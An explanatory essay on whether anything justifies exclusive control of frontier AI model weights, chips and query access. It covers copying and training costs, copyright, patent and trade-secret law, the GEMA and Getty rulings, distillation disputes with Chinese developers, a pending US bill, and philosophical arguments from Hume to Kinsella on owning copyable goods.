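# Grounds for exclusive control of frontier AI model weights and compute

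## What is being controlled: weights, chips and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of these models and decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price. Together with a small group of cloud and chip companies, they also decide who gets the machines that run these models. Exclusive control is the ability to decide alone who may hold, copy, run or query something. A company can have this control in practice, because nobody else can get access to the thing, or in law, because a court will stop anyone who tries.

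Several grounds might justify exclusive control. A company may have been first, done the work or put up the money. A legislature may have granted it an exclusive right for a limited time, as with a patent, or a regulator may allow only licensed firms to operate. But a ground that justifies exclusive control of a building full of chips may not justify it for model weights, which are a computer file.

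### The file, the chips and the answers

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code to run them. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with the output it should have produced and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and are stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can pass it on and, with enough hardware, run the model or train it further.

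Compute means the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Developers need it to train a model and then to run it for users. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost and scale of AI, estimated that the leading developers probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

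The third thing being controlled is access by query. A customer sends text or images to the company, which runs the model on them and returns an answer but never the weights. Claude, GPT and Gemini all work this way, and people in the industry call them closed models. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026), while others pay a monthly subscription.

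An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The largest to date is *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. K3 ranked fourth in the world on one general index that month, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, an article from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The gap varies by skill. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in October 2026.

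A company can withhold weights, chips or access without withholding the other two. Moonshot AI releases its model weights and sells access. Anthropic keeps its weights, sells access and rents much of its hardware from other firms. According to the Atlantic Council's article, a closed model never leaves its provider's control, which is true of the software but less true of the hardware. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models in third-party data centres, so the weights stay for long periods in the memory of chips that someone else physically controls.

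### Rivalrous and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can feasibly keep others from using it. Bread is both. Pay television is excludable but not rivalrous, since another subscriber does not make anyone's picture worse. Fish in the open sea are rivalrous but hard to keep others from catching, and a radio broadcast is neither rivalrous nor excludable. The three things that AI companies control, weights, chips and access, differ in these properties.

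| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, kept secret | No | Yes, while the secret holds |
| Weights, released for download | No | Hardly in fact; perhaps in law, through a licence |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, with walls and locks |
| Answers from a running model | Yes, because they use up chip time | Yes, by closing the account |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) notes that one person's use of a text or invention does not preclude use by any number of others. The same is true of weights. On the day K3's weights were released, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already selling the model's output through a single marketplace, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each company could use the weights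 without leaving less for the others, but each needed its own chips.

Model weights are excludable only until their holder releases them, and the holder cannot undo the release. If Moonshot AI took down its download page, the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

Operators process many requests on the same chips at once, so answering one customer's question does not prevent them from answering another's until the chips are full, which they often are. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also runs its compute as one pool, so each customer's question competes with other customers' questions and with the training of the next model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chip memory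 manufacturers ship through 2027 could support at most 33 to 171 million AI agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop rivals from copying its answers and training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A company that sells its model's answers therefore exposes some of what it protects by withholding the weights, and Western frontier developers forbid distillation in their terms of use.

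Some people must go without chips whoever controls them, so there has to be a rule about who gets them. That does not by itself favour private owners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need to avoid conflict over resources establishes only that there should be property rules of some kind, and these could equally give everyone a right of use or leave the decision to the community. Nobody has to go without weights, because they can be copied, so the case for keeping people out must rest on something else, such as the cost of making the model or the harm that some users might do with it. There is also a long dispute over whether anyone can own such copyable things at all.

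### Copying a model and running it

A model of K3's size, with 2.8 trillion weights stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A 10-gigabit network line carries 1.25 billion bytes a second, so it can transfer a complete copy in 2,240 seconds, or a little over 37 minutes. Copying leaves the original unchanged.

To run the copy at a useful speed, chips need to hold the weights in their own fast memory, not on a disk, because they multiply long rows of numbers by the weights for every token. A current data-centre chip such as Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so the 2,800-gigabyte file needs at least ten chips. The number rises with use, because each conversation also takes up memory and ten chips can serve only a limited number of people. A second operator running the same model would need at least ten more chips.

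K3 uses two techniques to shrink these numbers, but only the second reduces the memory it needs. First, Moonshot AI built the model from 896 blocks of weights, or "experts", of which only 16 work on any given token, so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips have to keep all the experts loaded because the next token may use different ones. Second, Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with weights compressed to about four bits, or half a byte, each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account. At that size, the copy takes about 21 minutes and the model fits on six chips.

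Compression cuts both figures by nearly the same proportion, so the asymmetry remains. Copying the weights occupies the network line for 21 minutes, while serving the model occupies six chips for as long as people use it. Jain and colleagues write that a competitor who obtained a provider's weights could serve the model at negligible marginal cost. This is true of copying the file but overstated for serving the model. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

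### What the original costs

Copying a model's weights is cheap because someone has already paid to train it. The clearest public estimate for a single training run concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running continuously for more than three months, and cost about $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of roughly $2 each and by adding the cost of wear on purchased chips to the electricity bill. Both gave $490 million, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

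Grok 4 is more than a year old, and training costs have been rising. In an earlier study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, which is closer to a doubling each year. It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed, because the estimates cover only some models and one new entry could change the trend.

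The final training run is also the smaller part of the bill. Before it, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. They found that final runs made up 12 per cent of the total at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the companies differ a good deal in size and business, and the final run was well under half of the total at each.

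More recent totals are far larger. Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use. According to Epoch AI, the bill for the third quarter alone was nearly $10 billion. None of this spending can be cleanly assigned to one model, because experiments contribute to several models, and a data centre, which costs $38 billion up front for a typical one-gigawatt site, outlasts the model that its first chips trained. Anyone who claims control of a set of weights as the return on an investment therefore has to specify which investment they mean, and the possible figures differ by a factor of ten or more.

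### Control in fact and a right against the world

Ownership involves more than physical control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides ownership of a tangible thing into four parts. The owner of a rack of chips, for example, is free to use it within the general law. She has a right to exclusive possession, so everyone else has a duty to keep off. She has the power to license others to do what would otherwise be trespass. She also has the power to transfer all of these entitlements to a new owner by sale, gift or will.

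Many philosophers and lawyers treat ownership as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case. Others object that property is a single relation between a person and a thing, or that its core is the owner's power to set the agenda for the thing's use. The bundle view is more useful for AI because different parties often hold different rights over the same thing. A company that leases chips may use them and exclude others from using them, but it cannot sell them. A customer with an account has only permission to use the service on the provider's terms.

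K3 is the oddest case because Moonshot AI gave up exclusive possession of the weights by publishing them online, yet still claims the power to license them. Under the terms Willison describes, a business that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. If that condition is only a contract, it binds only those who accepted it, but if Moonshot AI has a property right in the weights, it binds everyone, including a stranger who finds a copy on a second-hand disk.

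The difference shows when control fails. In the encyclopedia's example, workers occupy a steel factory to keep it running, and the owner calls the police, who clear the building at public expense. The encyclopedia argues that private property continually needs public justification because it puts public force behind one person's decisions. A company that keeps its weights on a locked server doesn't need the police while the lock holds, but the lock may fail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about hackers, hostile states and its own insiders. After a theft, the company has only its legal rights. Those rights are very useful for stolen chips, which the police can find and return. They help less with weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Even if the police seize the copy, nobody can be sure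 that it was the only one.

The question is on what ground anyone may hold exclusive control over weights, chips or access, for how long, and who loses by it. Duration and who loses are easy to overlook. Patents expire and chips wear out, but a secret has no time limit. When a company refuses someone a chip, someone else can use it, but withholding weights from one person leaves no more for anyone else.

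## How model weights are protected now: secrecy, contract and law

Companies that keep their weights closed protect them first by storing them on secure servers and giving customers only the model's outputs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, defines a closed-source model by this arrangement and by the owner's terms of access. A company can meet that definition without holding any patent or copyright.

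The United States has no intellectual property statute for AI, and its copyright, patent and trade mark acts do not define model weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin. Lawyers therefore combine several forms of protection: copyright for the code, patents for some of the methods, trade secret law for the weights, and contracts for dealings with customers. American law matters most here because most closed frontier models are American. But courts in Munich and London have already ruled on whether weights contain copies of other people's works, and no American court has yet done so.

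### Copyright needs a human author

Copyright would suit a developer well because it binds people who never signed a contract, survives publication, and in the United States lasts 95 years from publication for works that employees make for a company. But it covers only original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Tiwari recounts in a late 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

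Thaler's case concerned a picture, and because he had named no human author, the judges did not have to decide how much human involvement copyright requires. Applying the ruling to weights is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Chambers' guide says copyright in weights is unlikely because they are produced by training, not written by an author. It adds that no US court had directly decided the question by mid-2026.

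Developers can reply that engineers choose the model's architecture, training data and measure of success, and that courts have long protected compiled programs, whose ones and zeros nobody writes by hand. The comparison with compiled programs is weaker than it looks. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that a compiled program is the predictable result of running a particular compiler on source code that somebody wrote. Training software does not translate anything the engineers wrote, but searches for numbers that reduce the error, and no engineer picks any of them. Whatever expression the weights do carry comes largely from the training texts, most of which other people wrote.

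Spending hundreds of millions of dollars to produce weights does not help a company claim copyright in them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused copyright in a telephone directory's listings because the publisher had put in effort but nothing original. (European Union law does protect investment in a database, even if the database is not original.) Copyright does protect the code around the weights, so someone who stole a company's training programs along with the weights would infringe it, but someone who stole only the weights and ran them with free software probably would not.

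### Patents reach methods

A US patent can cover a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. A bare list of numbers is none of these, and Chambers' guide cites *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging*, a case about image-processing data, for this point. Ways of training or running a model can qualify, but only if the applicant claims a specific technical improvement. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the appeals court that hears patent cases held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new field is not enough. The patent office has become more open to AI claims, and in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) it told examiners not to rule them out as a category and to ask whether the claimed method improves how a computer works.

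A patent on a training method would stop a rival from using that method even if the rival had invented it independently. It would do little against someone who copied the weights, because the company has already done the training and the thief never performs the method. Patent applicants must also publish enough for a skilled person to repeat the invention. The patent office's appeal board rejected one set of AI claims because the applicant had disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system produced its scores. Developers commonly patent a few improvements and keep the weights, data and know-how secret.

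### Trade secret law protects the file for as long as it stays secret

Trade secret law fits weights best because it adds legal force to existing secrecy. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and most state laws, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Bare numbers qualify, the holder does not need to register anything, and protection has no time limit.

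Trade secret law forbids wrongful taking, such as hacking, bribery or an employee's breach of confidence. What counts as a reasonable measure to protect a secret depends on the circumstances. For AI companies, Chambers' guide lists tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, restricted repositories, rules for departing staff and confidentiality agreements. Since closed developers run their models in other companies' data centres, those agreements have to cover the cloud providers too. A company that is careless with its weights weakens its legal case against anyone who takes them.

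Trade secret law protects a developer's weights and the know-how behind them, but it does not prohibit independent development or reverse engineering. Two companies that train separate models will not end up with the same trillions of numbers, so a rival will not arrive at Anthropic's weights independently. It can, however, discover for itself how to train a model that does the same things equally well, and trade secret law does not prevent that.

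Moonshot AI gave up any trade secret in K3's weights when it posted them for download, because public disclosure ends the right. A company can also lose a trade secret through someone else's wrongdoing, whereas it would still own chips that were stolen from it. If a hacker stole a closed model and put it online, the company could sue the hacker and others who took the file knowing it was stolen. But courts may treat widely spread information as no longer secret, leaving the company with little legal claim against people who downloaded the model later.

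### Terms of use bind those who accept them

Companies rely on contract from day to day. If a customer violates the terms of use by distilling a model, the company can close the account and sue.

But a contract binds only its parties. Tiwari points out that someone who obtains a model's answers second-hand may have promised the company nothing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, does not fill the gap, because it prohibits unauthorised access and a paying customer has authorisation, even when using the service for a forbidden purpose.

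Terms are weaker still where the developer has published the weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 85 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had an explicit licence, but only 21 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Most had permissive open-source licences, which are copyright licences. A copyright holder can set conditions without users signing anything, because anyone who copies the work without permission infringes. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, however, users don't need that permission. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make this point in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), arguing that where copyright covers neither the weights nor the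 model's answers, it is unclear that a company has anything to license.

The terms then have to work as an ordinary contract, which requires consent. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as Chae and colleagues note, and many model pages do not link to their terms at all. The developer of a downloaded model also has few practical ways to find out what people do with it.

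K3's licence has the same weakness. Moonshot AI requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but under American law this condition is probably only a contract term. It may well bind a company that accepted it to download the file, but probably not someone who finds a copy on a second-hand disk. Large firms may comply anyway, if only to avoid being the test case.

### Authors' claims on the weights

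A developer probably has no copyright in its own weights, but the people whose works it trained on may have a copyright claim over those weights. During training, a model can memorise a text closely enough to reproduce it on request. If a memorised text counts as a copy, the developer made that copy when it trained the model, even if no customer ever asks for the text.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court after ChatGPT, when prompted, returned the lyrics of nine songs, some exactly and some slightly changed. On 11 November 2025 the court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that OpenAI had therefore reproduced them there as well as in its answers. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the judges considered it irrelevant that a model stores lyrics as probability values rather than readable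 text. German law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the judges applied that exception only to assembling the training data, not to what remains in the model afterwards. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

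OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), it argues that models keep no copies of their training data and only learn statistical relationships, from which they generate new text. In July 2026 the same chamber that ruled against OpenAI ruled for GEMA again. It found that Suno, a music generator, had reproduced six songs in its model and was also liable for copying them during training in the United States, according to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*. Because the same chamber decided both cases, the Suno ruling only weakly confirms the ruling against OpenAI.

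A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided the other way about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which developed the model. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training after Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty's remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing article, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. She still rejected the claim because the weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's pictures, as quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights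 from Stability AI v Getty*. It did not matter that Stability had made copies while building the model.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which she called a new and important question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

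The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case concerned lyrics that a language model had returned on request, while the London case concerned an image model and included evidence that it did not hold the pictures. Lemley and Cooper argue that whether the weights contain a copy varies from work to work, even within one model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, can reproduce most or all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* nearly word for word, yet many models return nothing substantial from other books in their training data, even after thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in the weights only where the work comes out readily. Lemley has defended AI companies in several copyright suits, but this conclusion does not favor his former clients.

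Whether weights contain copies of their training texts matters a great deal for open models. If they contain a copy of a novel, anyone who downloads them copies the novel, including a business that never asks the model about it. The business or the developer could still plead fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defense for training language models. One of the cases still ended in a settlement of about $1.5 billion, because Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books and kept them.

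Authors whose works are in a model do not own the model, but they can demand payment or seek an order to stop the use of works they can show are in it. Their right binds everyone, so unlike the developer's contract, it still applies when the file passes to someone new. The nearest thing to a property right in published weights may therefore belong to these authors rather than to the developer.

### Distillation

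Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher, without breaching the security around the teacher's weights. The student learns from worked examples, which takes much less effort than finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. It is often smaller than the teacher and has a different design, and its weights are its own, not copies of the teacher's.

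This puts distillation outside most of the law described above. The distiller has not copied the weights, so the trade secret in the file is intact. A machine wrote the answers, so under the *Thaler* rule they have no copyright. A paying customer has permission to access the system. That leaves the terms of use, which bind whoever accepted them. Tiwari concludes that distillation "is not obviously illegal".

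The best American precedent for the developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a company's rivals hired a hacker to collect 43 million life insurance quotes from its public website and then built a competing service. Although anyone could look up any one of those quotes, a federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and reasoned that using a bot to gather far more quotes than any person could might be improper. In 2024 it confirmed that the defendants had acted improperly and that conduct can be improper even where no other law forbids it.

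An AI developer might argue by analogy that each of a model's answers is public but millions of them together are not. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes were pieces of the database, while answers are not pieces of the weights. The insurance website also gave the public only implied permission to look things up, while an AI company sells its customers express permission to send automated queries in bulk. The 2024 court also noted that the defendants could not have done what they did without copying part of Compulife's copyrighted code. Tiwari considers the permission the central issue and proposes that Congress pass a narrow law against systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, leaving research and benchmarking alone.

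Developers can answer that their terms expressly withhold permission to train a rival. If a court accepted that, a breach of contract would also be a trade secret violation, and each company would decide through its own terms how far trade secret law reached.

### Theft or ordinary practice

American politicians mostly call extraction theft. Representative Bill Huizenga, who introduced the House bill, describes it as theft of US intellectual property, and a House committee report urged the Commerce Department to treat it as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The charge has some merit. The distiller gets for a small sum what cost the developer billions, and may then undercut the developer. In the cases that the companies complain of, the distiller also gains access through fraudulent accounts, which is wrong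 even if it pays for the service.

Distillation differs from ordinary theft because the developer still has its model. The distiller has paid for answers that nobody owns. Trade secret law has long allowed a company to buy a rival's product, study it and build its own. Distillation is also common in the industry. According to The Straits Times, developers tolerate it for training smaller, less advanced systems. Chae and colleagues report that other systems shaped many open-weight models through distillation or synthetic data, and that developers rarely disclose this in any standard form. Even the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives describes training on a model's answers with its owner's consent as a legitimate research method.

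Critics call AI companies hypocritical for objecting when others train on their models' answers, since the companies trained those models on books and web pages whose authors had not agreed. The comparison is fair but incomplete. The California judges who excused training on books found it transformative, and a language model is not much of a substitute for a novel, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained on. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware judge rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material because the tool would compete directly with the competitor's product, though an appeal is pending. American courts may therefore be less willing to excuse training that produces a direct rival. But Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce, and the AI companies probably have none in their models' answers.

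Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes Chinese developers as "freeriding", a more accurate word than "theft". Freeriding is lawful in most markets unless a particular rule forbids it, and here the rule is usually a contract. Distilling a model does not steal its weights. A customer who does it breaches the contract, and one who opened accounts under false names may also have committed fraud.

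### The accusations against Chinese companies

By April 2026, three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, faced accusations of extracting capabilities from American models. OpenAI had told the House committee on China that DeepSeek used ChatGPT's answers to build an imitation without its safeguards, and that the activity continued as OpenAI tried to stop it. Google and Anthropic had published similar findings. The three American companies, though competitors, had begun sharing information to detect such extraction. The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) that the administration promised a crackdown that month.

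CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that in July, days after K3's debut, a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If that is right, anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities of a closed American one. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that called industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese companies a national security threat.

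The accusations are detailed and come from several sources, but all are either competitors of the accused companies or a government that is itself in a contest with China. The competing companies base their accusations on what they saw on their own systems. A record of millions of exchanges is good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much of a rival model's ability came from those answers. K3 has its own architecture and needed a great deal of other training, and nobody has published a way to measure what share of its ability, if any, came from Claude.

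### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would rely on sanctions and leave copyright and trade secret law unchanged. The State Department would identify and publicly name foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks". Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict exports to foreign companies, and the president could block their property in the United States. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the bill would also close a loophole in the chip export controls, since a Chinese company that distils an American model needs fewer chips than one that trains its own.

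Under the bill, querying a closed model to train another one counts as an attack if it bypasses access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or violates terms that specifically forbid such training. It is not an attack if the owner permits it. The owner's terms of use therefore decide whether the querying is research or an offence, and a term that previously bound only customers would be backed by the US government.

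The bill would protect only American owners, and only against foreign attackers. As introduced, it covers companies from China, Russia and other named countries, and any other foreign company that carries out an attack. A French company that distilled an American model could be put on the list, but an American company that distilled the same model, or a French one, would face no consequences under the bill. Tiwari calls this the domestic gap. It fits the bill's national security purpose but is hard to reconcile with the word "theft" in the title, since a thief's nationality does not normally matter.

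Congress has not passed H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Tiwari still listed the bill as in committee in late 2026, along with the BLADE Act, a Senate bill from August also aimed at foreign adversaries. Both will lapse unless Congress acts before its current term ends in early January 2027. A milder third proposal, which members of both parties put forward in October, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

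### What technical defences can do

Companies could also try to make distillation more expensive or the resulting student models worse. *Countering Model Distillation*, a September 2026 paper from the US research institute RAND, argues that such measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive, and that broader policy tools might be needed. The measures are commercially difficult because a developer earns its money by selling good answers to large numbers of customers, and student models learn from good answers. Restricting or degrading those answers leaves the company with less to sell.

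Sanctions at least do not make the product worse. They might deter a company that needs American chips or customers, since both are scarce and can be withheld. But they can do nothing about a student model whose weights are already public.

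## Whether something copied at almost no cost can be owned

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people invented property because most things are too scarce to go round, and he saw no use for it where things were plentiful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asked why anyone should call an object theirs if, after someone else had taken it, "I need but stretch out my hand" to get another just as good. His examples were water and air, which people leave in common and can use lavishly without wronging anyone.

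Model weights are more like air, which Hume noted no one claims as property, than like land or bread, because copying them takes nothing from the holder. If people need property rules only to settle conflicts over things that not everyone can use at once, they don't need them for weights.

### Hume's argument step by step

Faraci (2014), in *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?*, sets out the argument in three steps before disputing it:

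1. Property rights are legitimate only where people need them.
2. People need them only to prevent the injury that one person's use of a thing can do to another.
3. One person's use can do such an injury only if the thing is scarce.

On this argument, nobody can legitimately have exclusive rights over things that are not scarce, and whoever wants to exclude others bears the burden of proof. This fits Hume's view that property is a human convention rather than a natural right.

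Air is limited but not scarce, because each breath leaves plenty of oxygen for everyone else. A disk that holds a model's weights is scarce, but the sequence of numbers on it is not, because anyone with a spare disk can store the same sequence.

Chips are scarce in Hume's sense. Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American abolitionist who believed in perpetual ownership of ideas, objected that this reasoning would also undermine ownership of physical things. If people may use anything as long as they do not get in each other's way, he wrote, a hammer should be free to different people at different times. The same argument could be made about a data centre that stands idle overnight. Palmer (1990), in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?*, replies that uses of a physical thing can collide later even if they do not now, and that holding a thing in reserve is itself a use. The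 reply works for chips, which a company may need at short notice. It does not justify withholding weights, because no future use of the file can get in the way of another.

Some critics go further than Hume and argue that information cannot be owned, just as nobody can own the number 2. Weights seem an especially clear case, since they are only numbers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property*, ownership may be the power to exclude others, which does not require physical possession. Even if the word "property" did not fit, legislators could create much the same right under another name, so the important question is whether anyone would be justified in excluding others.

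### Rights over patterns and other people's machines

As a libertarian, Palmer holds that people's rights over their own bodies and belongings strictly limit what anyone, including the state, may force them to do. He therefore goes further than Hume, arguing that exclusive rights over copyable things are unnecessary and also violate people's ownership of ordinary things.

If someone owns a computer, other people may not use it, but they can buy one like it or count on an abacus instead. If someone owned the method of using an abacus, nobody else could make one without permission, even from their own wood. The owner of a dance step could decide how other people may move their bodies. Palmer derives ownership of physical objects from people's ownership of their bodies, and he rejects patents and copyrights because they restrict the rights he starts from. He also cites the economist Arnold Plant,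 who observed that patents and copyrights create scarcity rather than arise from it.

Kinsella (2026), in *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, similarly argues that people can own only things they could come into physical conflict over. People act by using physical things, and knowledge guides them. Two cooks cannot use the same flour, but if each has their own, both can bake from the same recipe at once. In his view, an exclusive right over a recipe is a veto over how other people use their kitchens. Lawyers call such a veto a negative servitude, and homeowners often accept one when they buy a house in a neighbourhood with building rules. Kinsella has no objection to vetoes that property owners have agreed to. He objects to patents and copyrights because the state imposes them on owners who never agreed.

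A right against the world over K3's weights would be a veto of this kind. Moonshot AI could forbid a stranger who owns six suitable chips from loading certain numbers into them, even though the company has no share in the chips and no agreement with the stranger.

The veto would be narrower than Palmer's right over the abacus. Palmer objects to patents partly because two inventors can reach the same idea separately, and the one who files later loses the use of their own work. That will not happen with weights, since separate training runs produce different numbers. A right over one set of weights would leave everyone free to train their own model. But a right that covered only the exact numbers would be nearly useless, because a copier could change most of them by compressing the weights or training them a little further. To prevent this, the right would have to cover altered copies too,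 and courts would have to decide how much alteration makes a new model.

The legal scholar Wendy Gordon, replying to an earlier article by Palmer, agreed that intellectual property restrains other property but pointed out that all entitlements limit each other. A fence, for example, restricts where people can walk. Palmer's distinction still holds, because a fence closes one field while a right over a pattern covers every machine that could hold a copy. But the distinction is weaker for weights than for abacuses, since people remain free to build a substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legislators can also soften such a right by allowing certain uses without permission. That would narrow the veto Kinsella describes, but it would still be imposed without anyone's consent.

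Faraci has a different objection. Suppose someone builds a machine that makes unlimited hamburgers at no cost, and owns both the machine and the hamburgers. The hamburgers are not scarce, yet an owner who keeps them all does not restrict what anyone else does in their own kitchen. Kinsella's argument therefore applies to rights over patterns but not to all exclusive control of abundant goods. A company that keeps weights on its own servers is like the machine's owner, and Kinsella's objection applies only when the company tries to control copies on other people's machines.

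### Whether others have a claim to share

The philosopher Edwin Hettinger drew a milder conclusion in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989). Borrowing a guacamole recipe, he noted, does not leave its owner without it, as borrowing a lawn mower does. He therefore saw a strong prima facie case against giving one person the exclusive right to something everyone could use at the same time, in a passage quoted in Moore's *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited* (2012). A company can still defeat this presumption in favour of sharing by giving good enough reasons for exclusive control.

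Moore denies that there is any such presumption. Many people could have access to the same medical records, financial records, military secrets or private thoughts at once, but that gives nobody even a weak claim to see them. Moore expects Hettinger to reply that disclosure harms people in these cases, whereas copying does not. He answers with a thought experiment by the philosophers Don Hubin and Mark Lambeth, in which a doctor gives people a drug that puts them into an eight-hour trance and leaves them fully rested. Each night he puts their bodies to work in his laboratory. They are no worse off than if they had slept, yet he has clearly wronged them, because they have a claim to control their own bodies.

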